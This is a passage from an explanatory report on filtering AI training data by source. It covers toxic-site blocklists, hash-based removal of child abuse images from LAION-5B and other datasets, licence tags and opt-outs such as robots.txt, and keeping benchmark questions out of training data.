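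OpenAI used a blocklist of sexually explicit and offensive subreddits when it built the original WebText, but 4.3% of the documents were still toxic, twice the share in OpenWebText. WebText might have been worse without the blocklist. The comparison can't settle this, because the two datasets cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents. But the list clearly had gaps. Matching documents across the two datasets revealed at least 63,000 in WebText that people had also shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. About 40,000 of these were from r/The_Donald, a political community that Reddit had quarantined.

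Some gaps are hard to avoid because Reddit may act against a community long after a developer has collected its links. A page linked from a banned community can also reach a dataset through another community that isn't banned.

*RealToxicityPrompts* tested one more source label, the reliability ratings of news sites. Less reliable sites tended to have a higher share of toxic documents, but the rank correlation was only −0.35, where −1 would mean that the share always rose as reliability fell. A developer who blocked unreliable news sites to reduce toxicity would be relying on a rating of factual accuracy, which is a rather weak proxy.

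### The case for a short list

Defenders of site lists can accept most of this and still argue that some harmful material is concentrated on a few sites, and that blocking those sites removes it with very little work. Pornography is the best example. An audit of DataComp's CommonPool, a large set of captioned web images, found that 1.03% of the samples came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare labels as unsafe for work. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which describes the audit, notes that a developer could remove these samples without downloading or checking any images, but that this wouldn't remove all such material.

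The numbers for text are encouraging too. Sexual pages made up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.9% of FineWeb, a fall of 1.3 percentage points. In the test by Penedo and colleagues, the UT1 site list matched only 0.73% of pages, and some of those were harmless, so unless the crawls differed greatly, other filters must have contributed to the fall.

Blocking Kiwi Farms alone could remove a noticeable share of the hateful and extremist text in the Dolma sample. The site supplied five documents, or 0.0025% of the sample, so blocking it would lose almost no useful text even if all five were harmless. If all five were hateful, they would be about 5% of the roughly 100 harmful documents that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated were in the sample. They counted these five but didn't report reading them. Blocking any other site they listed would achieve less, since none supplied more than four documents.

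Online platforms may also keep toxic text out of training data by removing material from banned sources before crawlers collect it. None of the ten extremist texts was jihadist, and Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest this may be because platforms remove material from officially banned terrorist organisations, most of which are jihadist. Ten texts are too few to be sure. A random ten would contain no jihadist texts about 11% of the time even if a fifth of the extremist documents in Dolma were jihadist.

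## Can child abuse images be kept out by avoiding certain sites?

Site lists work best against pornography, much of which is on sites that publish little else. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is far rarer and far more serious. Producing or distributing it is a crime in most countries, and every new copy harms the child again. A model may also need only a few such images to produce many realistic new ones, according to *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (Axios, 2023). Developers therefore want to remove all of it.

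### The 2023 audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it from Common Crawl, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION never distributed the images, so anyone who wanted them had to download them from the original sites, and there was no central copy to inspect or clean.

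LAION had filtered the list for abuse material before releasing it, but some got through. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared images from the dataset with databases of known abuse material, using exact and perceptual hashes. He also used classifiers to find images that might not be in any database. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to the technology news site 404 Media. He had examined just over 32 million entries, about 0.6% of the dataset, and thought his count was likely "a significant undercount", as The Register reported in *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

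The abuse images came from many kinds of site, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. This makes a blocklist very inefficient. If a social media site supplied 50 million images to a dataset and 100 of them were abusive, blocking the site would remove half a million harmless images for each abusive one. Blocking the adult sites would remove much less useful data, since most developers don't want images from those sites, but it would not remove the abuse images that came from social media.

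Sites that exist mainly to share abuse material are the obvious ones to block, but a list of them would go out of date quickly, while the large mixed sites stay online. Child protection organisations try to get this material taken down, and LAION (2024) notes that they sometimes get a whole web domain removed.

### Cleaning the list with hashes

LAION withdrew the dataset when the Stanford report came out. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after working with two child protection charities, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

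LAION didn't open any suspect links, because the images behind them might be illegal. In early 2023, it had computed a hash of every image so that users could detect whether someone had swapped the image behind a link. It compared these hashes with the ones that the two charities and Thiel had provided for known abuse material.

| List | Hashes on the list | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre, images | 14 million | 1,129 |
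| IWF, images | 2.2 million | 17 |
| IWF, web addresses | Not stated | 1 |
| Thiel, images | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some links matched more than one list, and LAION removed 2,236 in total, about one in every 2.6 million. Thiel's short list had so many matches because he compiled it from this dataset.

Only one match came from a web address. This is a weak test of site filtering, since LAION doesn't say how many addresses were on the list, and each hash on it covers a single address, not the whole site. But filtering by address does have a basic weakness, because reposting an unaltered image elsewhere changes its address while the file's hash stays the same.

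Still, computing an image's hash requires downloading the image, so it makes sense to block known addresses first and then check the hashes of whatever the crawler collects.

The results also depended heavily on who compiled the list. The Canadian list was about six times as long as the IWF's but produced 66 times as many image matches. A developer with only the IWF's lists would have removed at most 18 links and might have concluded that the dataset was nearly clean.

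LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected abuse material, and says this refutes higher estimates extrapolated from the Stanford report. The claim has some support, because LAION searched the whole dataset and the charities' lists added only about 520 links to those that matched Thiel's. Many of the links were probably also dead by then. But the figure is an upper bound only for exact copies of images that Thiel or the charities had already identified, because LAION's exact hashes would miss resized images and Thiel used perceptual hashes on only 0.6% of the entries.

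LAION also removed about 65 million other entries, 1.1% of the dataset, because a classifier rated the image very likely unsafe and the caption contained suspicious words. These removals may have caught some abuse images that weren't on any list. They also hide the 2,236 links among millions of mostly harmless ones, so nobody can find them by comparing the old dataset with the new one.

Developers can inspect an ordinary URL blocklist, but a readable list of abuse images would help offenders find the images. The charities share hashes instead, so developers have to trust that the entries are correct.

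### NudeNet

Some developers can't avoid adult sites because they need images from them. NudeNet, for example, is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. The images came from social media, image hosts and pornography sites.

In 2025 the charity that had helped LAION checked the collection with image matching and manual review. It found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims.

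This is about one image in 1,000, roughly 2,500 times the rate LAION found. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the Canadian Centre used a broader category and its staff looked at images. Still, a collection of sexual images from the web very likely has a much higher rate than a general one. The true number may be higher, since the review did not search for abuse material that was new to the charity.

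People had been able to download NudeNet since June 2019. The Canadian Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It looked more closely at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Many of these researchers probably assumed the dataset was safe because it was widely used in research, which is also a judgement based on source.

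### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scans the data it collects from the public web for known abuse material before training its models on it. In 2025 it removed 1,098,047 possible items and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearing house to which American companies must report suspected abuse material. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, quotes a NCMEC official who called Amazon "really an outlier".

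Nearly all of the reports were wrong. On 22 April 2026, Amazon (2026) wrote to Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that people had since reviewed the items, confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and found that 99.60% were false positives. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, so earlier press accounts that treated the million reports as real finds are out of date.

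The scan made so many mistakes even though it was wrong about only a tiny share of harmless files. On its website, Amazon says that it scanned "billions of pieces" of content but gives no exact number. If it scanned two billion, about the lowest number that this could mean, then:

false positive rate = 1,093,671 ÷ 2,000,000,000 ≈ 0.05%

precision = 4,376 ÷ 1,098,047 ≈ 0.4%

The scan would then have wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 1,800. But it found only one real item in every 457,000 files, so it raised 250 false alarms for each real item. For half of the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have had to be 250 times lower. If Amazon scanned more than two billion files, the false positive rate was below 0.05%, but still only 0.4% of the alerts were right.

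Amazon said in January that it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". An exact hash either matches or doesn't, so Amazon was presumably using perceptual hashes, which can be more or less similar to each other. A looser threshold catches more altered copies of known images, but also more unrelated pictures with similar hashes.

A loose threshold is reasonable if the developer does nothing more than drop the flagged files. Amazon dropped roughly one file in 2,000, which would hardly affect a model. But a loose threshold is bad for automatic reports to an organisation that has to act on them.

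The reports had already caused another misunderstanding. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", and Amazon had ticked it, apparently because the files came from AI training data. Some press coverage in 2025 took the ticked boxes to describe the images themselves, and concluded that a large number of abuse images were AI-generated. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that Amazon submitted at least 78% of the reports with a ticked box in the first half of that year. Amazon says none of its reports concerned an AI-generated image.

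### Reports without a source

Even the correct reports were of little use at first. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they included neither the file nor its hash, and almost nothing about where the file had come from. "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports," Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, said in the story that The Star carried.

Amazon said it had obtained the data from third parties. It also told Engadget, for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to make them actionable. But NCMEC told Congress that an Amazon representative had described the company's systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information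 on Online Child Exploitation*.

By April, Amazon had supplied URLs for the confirmed items "where available", so at least some of them could be traced. Amazon did not state in its letter how many.

A URL is valuable because NCMEC can use it to ask the host to remove the image. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and hosts took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Removal also prevents later crawlers from collecting the file, which matters for training data because known images can stay online for a long time. LAION found it worrying that about 1,000 of the links in its dataset still worked more than a year after it had assembled the list. The police can also use the URL to start looking for whoever posted the image.

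Source metadata was therefore essential, even though it would have made a poor filter. Hash matching and human review identified the abusive images, and the URLs let other people work to get them taken down. A developer that discards the URLs after downloading the files can still clean its own dataset, but it leaves the images online.

Amazon staff now review matches from the public web before reporting them, and the reports now include source URLs, file names and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

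After the corrections, Amazon looks like less of an outlier. Other companies sent NCMEC more than 12,000 reports in 2025 about abuse material they said they had found in training data. That is nearly three times Amazon's confirmed total, although some of these reports may also be false positives.

### New images and the limits on checking

A hash list can contain only images that somebody has already found. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to their shared list, which held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. These reviews help keep innocent pictures off the list, but they also mean that a new image can circulate for some time before any scan detects it.

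AI image generators make this problem worse because they can produce new abuse images quickly. The IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Even an older dataset needs repeated checks. LAION used lists from July 2024, and analysts may since have identified other abuse images already in the dataset.

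Classifiers can help find abuse images that nobody has listed. Thiel's audit turned up many new candidates, which outside parties then verified. But the law restricts who can do this verification, because possessing abuse images is generally a crime and opening a link downloads a copy. The Stanford researchers did not view the images and relied on the Canadian Centre to confirm matches where it could. The Canadian Centre recommends that anyone who distributes or uses a training dataset work with authorities or organisations that can verify such images.

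Recall is especially hard to measure for child abuse images because few developers could safely look through a random sample of the images a filter had passed. The material is also so rare that even a sample of 100,000 files would probably contain none. Amazon paid for a costly human review of its million alerts, but that review can't show how many abuse images the scan missed.

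## Do licence tags and site opt-outs show which works may be used?

To decide which works they may train on, developers rely on source metadata, mainly the licence tag attached to a work and the opt-out that a website publishes. They need this metadata because software can't determine from the contents of a novel or a program who owns it or what the owner allows, whereas it can recognise a known abuse image from the file itself.

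Copyright usually protects an original text even without a notice. A licence is the owner's permission to use the work on certain terms. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0 for software or CC BY for text, require little more than credit and a copy of the notice. Share-alike and copyleft licences also require anyone who publishes an adapted version to keep the same terms, and some other licences forbid commercial use. Public-domain works need no licence because their copyright has expired or never applied.

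A licence tag is valid only if the person who attached it had the right to license the work. Republishing a work under a licence its owner never gave is called licence laundering, though many people do it by accident.

### What the tag refers to

A licence tag can refer to a dataset, a website, a code repository, a single file or a quoted passage. Licences often differ between these layers.

Dolma and FineWeb both carry ODC-By, a dataset licence that covers the work of compiling the collection but not the documents in it, as *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) points out. A newspaper article in FineWeb still belongs to whoever owned it before. In *Building Public Data for LLMs*, a talk on the Open Source Initiative's website, Biderman gives an example of the opposite problem, Harvard's Institutional Books, which contains only public domain books but has a restrictive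 licence on the collection.

On websites, the common error is to apply a licence notice to more than it covers. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a marker for one of three open Creative Commons licences. The search also returned pages that only credited an openly licensed photograph and were otherwise unlicensed. They therefore manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

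For code, the problem is copying between repositories. To build *The Stack*, a dataset of permissively licensed code, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded 137 million repositories from GitHub. These held 51.76 billion files, but only 5.28 billion were distinct, so each appeared about ten times on average. Copies of a file can be in repositories with different licences, and the team kept a file if at least one of those repositories had a permissive licence.

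This rule keeps a permissive file that somebody has copied into a restrictive project, but it also accepts any restrictive file that has been copied into a permissive one. About 12% of the repositories had an MIT or Apache licence. If people copied files at random, a restrictive file with ten copies would have about a 73% chance of reaching one of these. Real copying isn't random, so this only shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of copies. Requiring every repository containing a file to be permissive would be safer but would lose many usable files, since the team's software found no licence in over 80% of repositories.

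A licence tag can be correct for a work's original content but wrong for a passage copied into it. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) found 214 snippets on that programming site that might violate the licence of the software they came from, and 7,112 copies of these snippets in 2,427 GitHub projects. People who paste a few lines of code usually leave out the licence notice at the top of the file. The Common Pile has a similar weakness, because public domain government publications sometimes quote books that are still in copyright.

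### How often the tags are wrong

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), a group of AI researchers and legal experts, audited 1,858 datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. They looked for a licence that the creators had given specifically to the data, and compared it with the tags on three hosting sites. The sites had no usable licence tag for 69 to 72% of the datasets. Even after a manual search, the team found no licence for 31%.

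GitHub's labels were too permissive for 29% of the datasets, Hugging Face's for 27% and those of Papers with Code for 16%. These figures include datasets with no tag whose real licence restricts use. A developer who filters by tag would skip those anyway, and needs to know how often a tag that allows commercial use is right. The audit's published counts give the answer:

| Hosting site | Datasets tagged for commercial use | Audit agreed (precision) | Share of all commercially usable datasets that had the tag (recall) |
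|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 | 67% | 41% |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 38% | 21% |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 89% | 37% |

A filter based on Hugging Face's tags would therefore have been wrong about most of the datasets it accepted, and would have missed four-fifths of the usable ones. Of the 286 datasets it would have wrongly accepted, the auditors found no data licence for 164 and a non-commercial or academic-only licence for 122. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence on a repository's code for a licence on the data.

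The auditors treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which is debatable. The terms forbid using the output to build competing models, but they are a contract and may not bind people who never agreed to them. A more serious limitation is that the auditors accepted the licence chosen by a dataset's creators, who had often compiled other people's text. Some tags that passed the audit may therefore also be wrong about the underlying works.

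Nobody could repeat this manual search for every dataset. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) collected metadata for 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face, almost 200 times as many as the initiative had checked.

Newer audits use software to follow the tags downstream. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset, through a model trained on it, to an application that used the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. The problem was concentrated in a few popular datasets. One tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a definite licence although its dataset had none. Clarifying the rights to those few datasets would therefore help many users.

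A dataset's share-alike tag survived through the model to the application in only 4.7% of chains, compared with 95.1% for permissive tags. Jewitt and colleagues call the loss of such a tag laundering, which assumes that the dataset's terms should bind the model, a legally unsettled question. Software developers commonly choose a permissive licence anyway, so the 95.1% isn't evidence that they took care to preserve the dataset's terms. The figures show that a model's tag is a poor guide to the rights to its training data. However, the sample is selective, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare what they were trained on.

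A correct tag may also lack the documents that should come with it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets lacked the full licence text. This is probably less serious than laundering, because an owner who picks an MIT tag presumably means to give permission. But MIT and similar licences require users to pass on the licence text and copyright notice as a condition of that permission, which later users can't do if they never received them.

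### How the Common Pile dealt with laundering

Kandpal and colleagues tried to avoid these errors when they built the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte dataset. They included a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. They left out three large collections that other developers had used: OpenAlex, an index of research papers; YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts; and a copy of the discussion site Hacker News hosted on the data platform Kaggle.

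Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI and worked on the dataset, explains some of these decisions. An account named "Y Combinator", after the company that runs Hacker News, had posted the Kaggle copy with MIT and CC0 tags. The company couldn't confirm that it had authorised this, and Hacker News itself forbids commercial use. On YouTube, people had marked clips from *Breaking Bad* and whole episodes of *Sailor Moon* as CC BY.

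The team tried using software to detect licences on web pages, but found it unreliable. Biderman gives several reasons:

- Many sites show the licence as an icon, which a program that reads only text will miss.
- The notice is often in a footer or sidebar that an AI agent can't reach.
- Owners write their own terms, or contradict themselves with notices such as "CC-BY-SA, all rights reserved".
- A site's crawling rules may conflict with its licence.

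People and AI tools both checked the web sources, and another person reviewed their disagreements. In these cases, the human checker was usually right. Reliability improved greatly when the team asked reviewers to find a reason to reject a source instead of asking them whether it was usable.

Licences were easier to identify for code. *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI's blog post announcing the dataset, says that existing tools for detecting licences in repositories were good enough. One likely reason is that programmers conventionally put a standard licence text in a file called LICENSE.

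For YouTube, the team chose more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material and took only their CC BY videos. It spot-checked the results and dropped a whole channel if it found a problem video. This yielded over 1.1 million videos. The method still filters by source, but it relies on the channel's record as well as the licence tag, and somebody has looked at each channel.

To test the dataset, Kandpal and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma. The version trained on one trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It did well on knowledge and code, but worse on two tests of everyday common sense. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on FineWeb did better on most benchmarks than one trained on this dataset. EleutherAI attributes this to FineWeb's larger pool of pages, which allowed stricter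 selection for quality.

Open text can therefore support a decent model on a modest training budget. The experiments don't show whether there is enough of it for a frontier model. Even training the second Comma model on two trillion tokens required using some sources up to 16 times.

### MixtureVitae's looser rule

MixtureVitae describes its approach as "permissive-first". The dataset starts with openly licensed and public domain text, then adds sources that its developers consider low-risk even without an explicit licence. They often judged the risk small enough to accept where the Common Pile team had doubts and left a source out.

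*MixtureVitae* includes about 11 billion tokens from government websites other than those of the US federal government, whose works are generally free of copyright. Its developers argue that governments publish such pages for the public and are unlikely to lose sales if a model is trained on them. The developers rely on fair use, the American rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and on the European exceptions for text and data mining.

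They also searched other web pages for licence keywords such as "CC-BY-SA" and dropped pages with phrases such as "all rights reserved". An unlicensed article would still pass if it credited an openly licensed photograph and contained no restrictive phrase. The dataset also includes YouTube Commons, which the Common Pile team had rejected.

Looser rules seem to have helped with mathematics. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on MixtureVitae solved 53% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while one trained on Comma's data solved 6%. Most of this gain seems to come from MixtureVitae's instruction, reasoning and mathematics data rather than from the questionable websites. In a shorter training run, removing that data lowered the score from 47% to 3%, while removing all the web data lowered it to 41%.

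Much of that data is synthetic, written by a program or another model. The MixtureVitae developers used only output from models with permissive licences. The Common Pile team avoided text written by language models, because nobody has established whether people may put any licence they like on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. A permissive tag on the model doesn't settle that question, as the chains traced by Jewitt and colleagues show.

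### What a robots.txt file controls

Opt-outs work the other way round. The developer may take everything except what somebody has reserved, so an owner who does nothing is included.

The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website, such as example.org/robots.txt. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should avoid. A cooperative crawler reads the file before fetching anything else, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

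A robots.txt rule covers only the site that hosts it. If a newspaper blocks AI crawlers but another site reprints one of its articles without blocking them, a crawler that obeys robots.txt can still collect the article from the second site. The newspaper can't prevent this by editing its own file.

The person who controls a site's robots.txt file may not own the works on the site. A freelance writer who still owns an article can't edit the newspaper's robots.txt, and a platform that blocks crawlers also blocks access to the pages of users who want AI models to learn from their work.

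Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a page, but it doesn't withdraw old copies if the site later opts out. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) therefore applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages going back years. They removed documents from sites that had since blocked the main AI crawlers, which cut the dataset's tokens by 8%. The paper's project page lists more than 487,000 English and 333,000 multilingual web domains that restrict such crawlers.

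They then checked how much text from three of the blocked sites remained. The table shows the share of all documents that contained a 50-gram from each site.

| Site | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The share of documents with *New York Times* text fell by only a quarter, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

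The other two sites show why a match doesn't always mean an opt-out has failed. The surviving Medical Xpress matches were text the site had republished from elsewhere, so its opt-out perhaps shouldn't determine whether the original may be used. Most of the Stack Exchange matches were references to other websites.

A rightsholder can instead attach the reservation to the work, for example in a data field inside an image file. It stays with an exact copy wherever somebody posts it, but software that resizes or converts the image may delete it. Plain text has no such field. The author can add a sentence that forbids AI training, but anyone who copies the text can leave it out, and a developer's extraction tool may remove it along with the page footer.

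A third option is to match the text itself against a register of reserved works, much as child protection charities match images against their hash lists. This would find copies on any site, but telling an authorised reprint from a pirated copy would still require information from outside the text, because the two can be identical.

### What the European code asks for

European Union law allows developers to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not expressly reserved this use. Rights holders can make the reservation in any appropriate manner, not only through robots.txt.

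The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. On copyright, its signatories promise to:

- use crawlers that follow robots.txt;
- comply with other machine-readable reservations, attached to either the work or its location, if they are an adopted standard or widely used and technically mature;
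- avoid bypassing paywalls and similar barriers;
- keep their crawlers off sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers.

The last of these is a URL blocklist that includes only sites identified by a court or public authority, which is an unusually high standard of evidence. That should keep wrongful entries rare. But the list will miss new piracy sites until an authority acts, and it can't stop a crawler from finding the same pirated book on an ordinary file-sharing site.

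These promises apply to crawlers that the signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. If a developer instead downloads a dataset that somebody else has already collected, the code leaves the use of that material to ordinary copyright law. The promises therefore do little to protect a work that was in an old dataset before its owner opted out.

### What obeying opt-outs costs

Developers sometimes object that models need data from sites that have opted out. Fan and colleagues tested this by measuring the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and one trained only on data that respects opt-outs. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of each version of FineWeb-Edu.

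Across ten general benchmarks, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% and the model trained only on compliant data averaged 42.8%. The difference is almost certainly noise, because it depends on the compliant model's 5.3-point lead on one benchmark, and it's hard to see why removing data would have caused that lead. The compliant model did noticeably worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on questions that present false facts.

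The researchers next simulated every news publisher opting out by removing 1,158 news sites, another 4% of the tokens. The average was still 42.6%. They suggest that the same facts were available elsewhere, partly in republished articles. If so, the small effect of compliance on performance is less reassuring for publishers, because some of the text that maintained that performance was copied from their own articles.

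Medicine was an exception. The researchers took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without text from blocked medical sites. Including the text raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. A shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total showed no consistent gain.

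These models were small, and the differences on medical questions were only about two points. A larger model can memorise more from each source, so it might lose more when a specialist site opts out. Based on these results, though, developers have little excuse to ignore robots.txt when training models for general knowledge.

Opting out also slightly reduced copying. Given the first 256 tokens of a *New York Times* article, the model trained on everything produced text whose longest match with the original averaged 23.1, against 21.3 for the compliant model. The model trained on everything also answered slightly more questions about the articles correctly, 28.9% against 27.5%.

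### Opting out by username

To opt out of The Stack, programmers enter their GitHub username in a lookup tool, see which of their repositories are in the dataset, and can ask for them to be removed. The Turing Way, a handbook on data science, notes that they can choose individual repositories.

The Stack's opt-out covers public repositories under a programmer's username. Kocetkov and colleagues left opt-outs for contributions to other people's repositories to future work. The opt-out also doesn't cover forks, which are copies of a repository under other accounts, unless their owners opt out too or BigCode, the project behind The Stack, searches separately for copies. Each distinct file appeared in about ten places on average, so a lot of a programmer's code could remain in the dataset.

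Deleting the original from GitHub may not help either. BigCode warns that the second version of The Stack uses an independent archive, which may have kept repositories that are no longer on GitHub.

The request then has to reach everyone who has already downloaded the dataset. By May 2023, people had downloaded it 50,200 times. Its terms require users to switch to the newest usable version, but this is hard to enforce. A new version also doesn't change models already trained on the old one.

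An automatic search for identical files would catch many forks, and BigCode already computes the hashes it would need. But removing the matches could take code from projects whose owners have a valid licence to use and redistribute it and don't mind sharing it. BigCode would have to decide whether the original author's wish overrides theirs.

### When permission isn't needed

In a blog post on the Common Pile, Weinberg raises a more basic objection, that licence tags don't show whether a developer needs a licence at all. The developer must follow the licence only if training isn't fair use, because fair use doesn't require the owner's permission.

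American courts have not ruled consistently on whether fair use covers training AI on copyrighted works. In 2025 one court accepted a fair use defence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, while another rejected it in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Jewitt and colleagues cite the two cases as evidence that the outcome depends on the facts, and say that courts and the US Copyright Office have looked especially at whether the new product competes with the original.

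In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on the books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. A developer could therefore lawfully train on a purchased book and still be liable for downloading the same text from a pirate library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *Don't Trust the Label*.

Books3, one of the datasets of pirated books that developers used, had an MIT licence tag. Its 196,640 books came from the pirate library Bibliotik, whose operators had no right to license them. A filter based on licence tags would therefore have accepted a dataset that a check of the books' origin would have ruled out.

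Most open licences still require credit to the author, and Weinberg asks what that would mean for a model trained on two trillion tokens. A dataset can list the author of each document, but nobody has a practical way to credit all of them in each answer the model gives. If a court decided that training requires permission and that this permission depends on giving credit, even a perfectly labelled dataset might not be enough to meet the licence terms.

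There is also no agreed limit on how many wrong tags a dataset may contain. Biderman describes an audit of 1,000 papers that finds seven with the wrong licence, and asks whether a developer should use the other 993. At that rate, a dataset of one trillion tokens would contain about seven billion with the wrong licence, if the papers were typical and of similar length. Weinberg adds that who owns the tokens may matter too, since even ten could be a problem if they belonged to Disney. For now, Biderman says, each organisation has to decide case by case with its own lawyers.

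## Does excluding a benchmark's own files keep its questions out?

Copies also make it harder for developers to keep test questions out of training data. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions and answers may recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates its ability. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. Developers can search for copied questions with n-gram overlap, and they can also exclude questions by source, without comparing any text.

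### Three source rules

The simplest rule is to leave out the benchmark's own files. Most benchmarks are on GitHub or Hugging Face, often with a training split developers may use and a test split they should not. *K2-Horizon* lists other ways the same questions can still get into the training data: web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from them, and public datasets that include test splits.

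A dataset's name may not reveal that it contains benchmark questions. *II Thought RL v0* reports that, of the 500 mathematics problems in the benchmark MATH-500, nearly 20 appear in OpenR1 and at least 100 in DeepScaler, both datasets for training models to reason.

Some benchmarks consist of material that was already public. Each problem in the coding benchmark SWE-bench comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python repositories, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains. If a developer excludes the benchmark's files from the training data, the original issues and their fixes are still on GitHub. The developer could exclude the 12 repositories too, but people often copy code between repositories, so much of the fixed code would probably remain elsewhere.

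Another rule uses a canary string, a long random code that a benchmark's creators put in its files, with a request that developers drop any file containing it. Software has to read the file to find the string, but the string works like a source label because it only identifies where the file came from. Unlike a web address, it stays with an exact copy of the file on any site. It is also useful after training, because a model can complete the string only if it appeared somewhere in the training data.

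The string does little to keep out individual questions. Someone who discusses one question in a blog post has no reason to include the string, and someone who translates the questions or converts them to another format may leave it out. The rule can also remove a harmless page that only mentions the string.

The third rule is a date cutoff, which admits only text from before the benchmark's release. A page that Common Crawl collected before then is very unlikely to contain a copy of the finished benchmark, but it may contain the old exam or GitHub issue that a question came from. The rule also excludes a lot of data, since protecting a benchmark released in 2021 would mean dropping every later page. It is less reliable for synthetic data, because a 2026 model that rewrites web pages from 2020 may add test questions it memorised during training.

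Testers can instead choose questions that are newer than the training data. LiveCodeBench records the release dates of programming contest problems for this purpose. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA tested its larger model on 454 of these problems, released between August 2024 and May 2025. Because the model is from 2026, the problems had been public for months before its training ended, and their release dates can't show that the model hadn't seen them.

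### What blocking one website leaves behind

Experiments with search agents, which are language models that look things up on the web while answering, give some idea of what remains after a developer blocks a benchmark's main host. Search-time contamination occurs when the agent finds a test question together with its answer. The rates below don't carry over to a training crawl, because the agent is actively looking for the question and isn't training on the page, but a crawl could collect the same copies from the web.

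In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents' searches returned copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face, which the researchers traced to uploads by other users. A benchmark's owner can require people to request access, but anyone granted access can repost the files without that restriction.

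When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that figure is in percentage points, the copies had raised the score on the whole exam by only about half a point, though that could still change the ranking of two closely matched models.

Agents kept most of the benefit of search after the site was blocked. The most thorough agent, Sonar Deep Research, scored roughly three times as high with search as without it, and the block reduced that gain only modestly. Some of the remaining benefit surely came from legitimate research, and some may have come from copies of the benchmark in papers, blogs and mirror sites, but the experiment can't separate the two.

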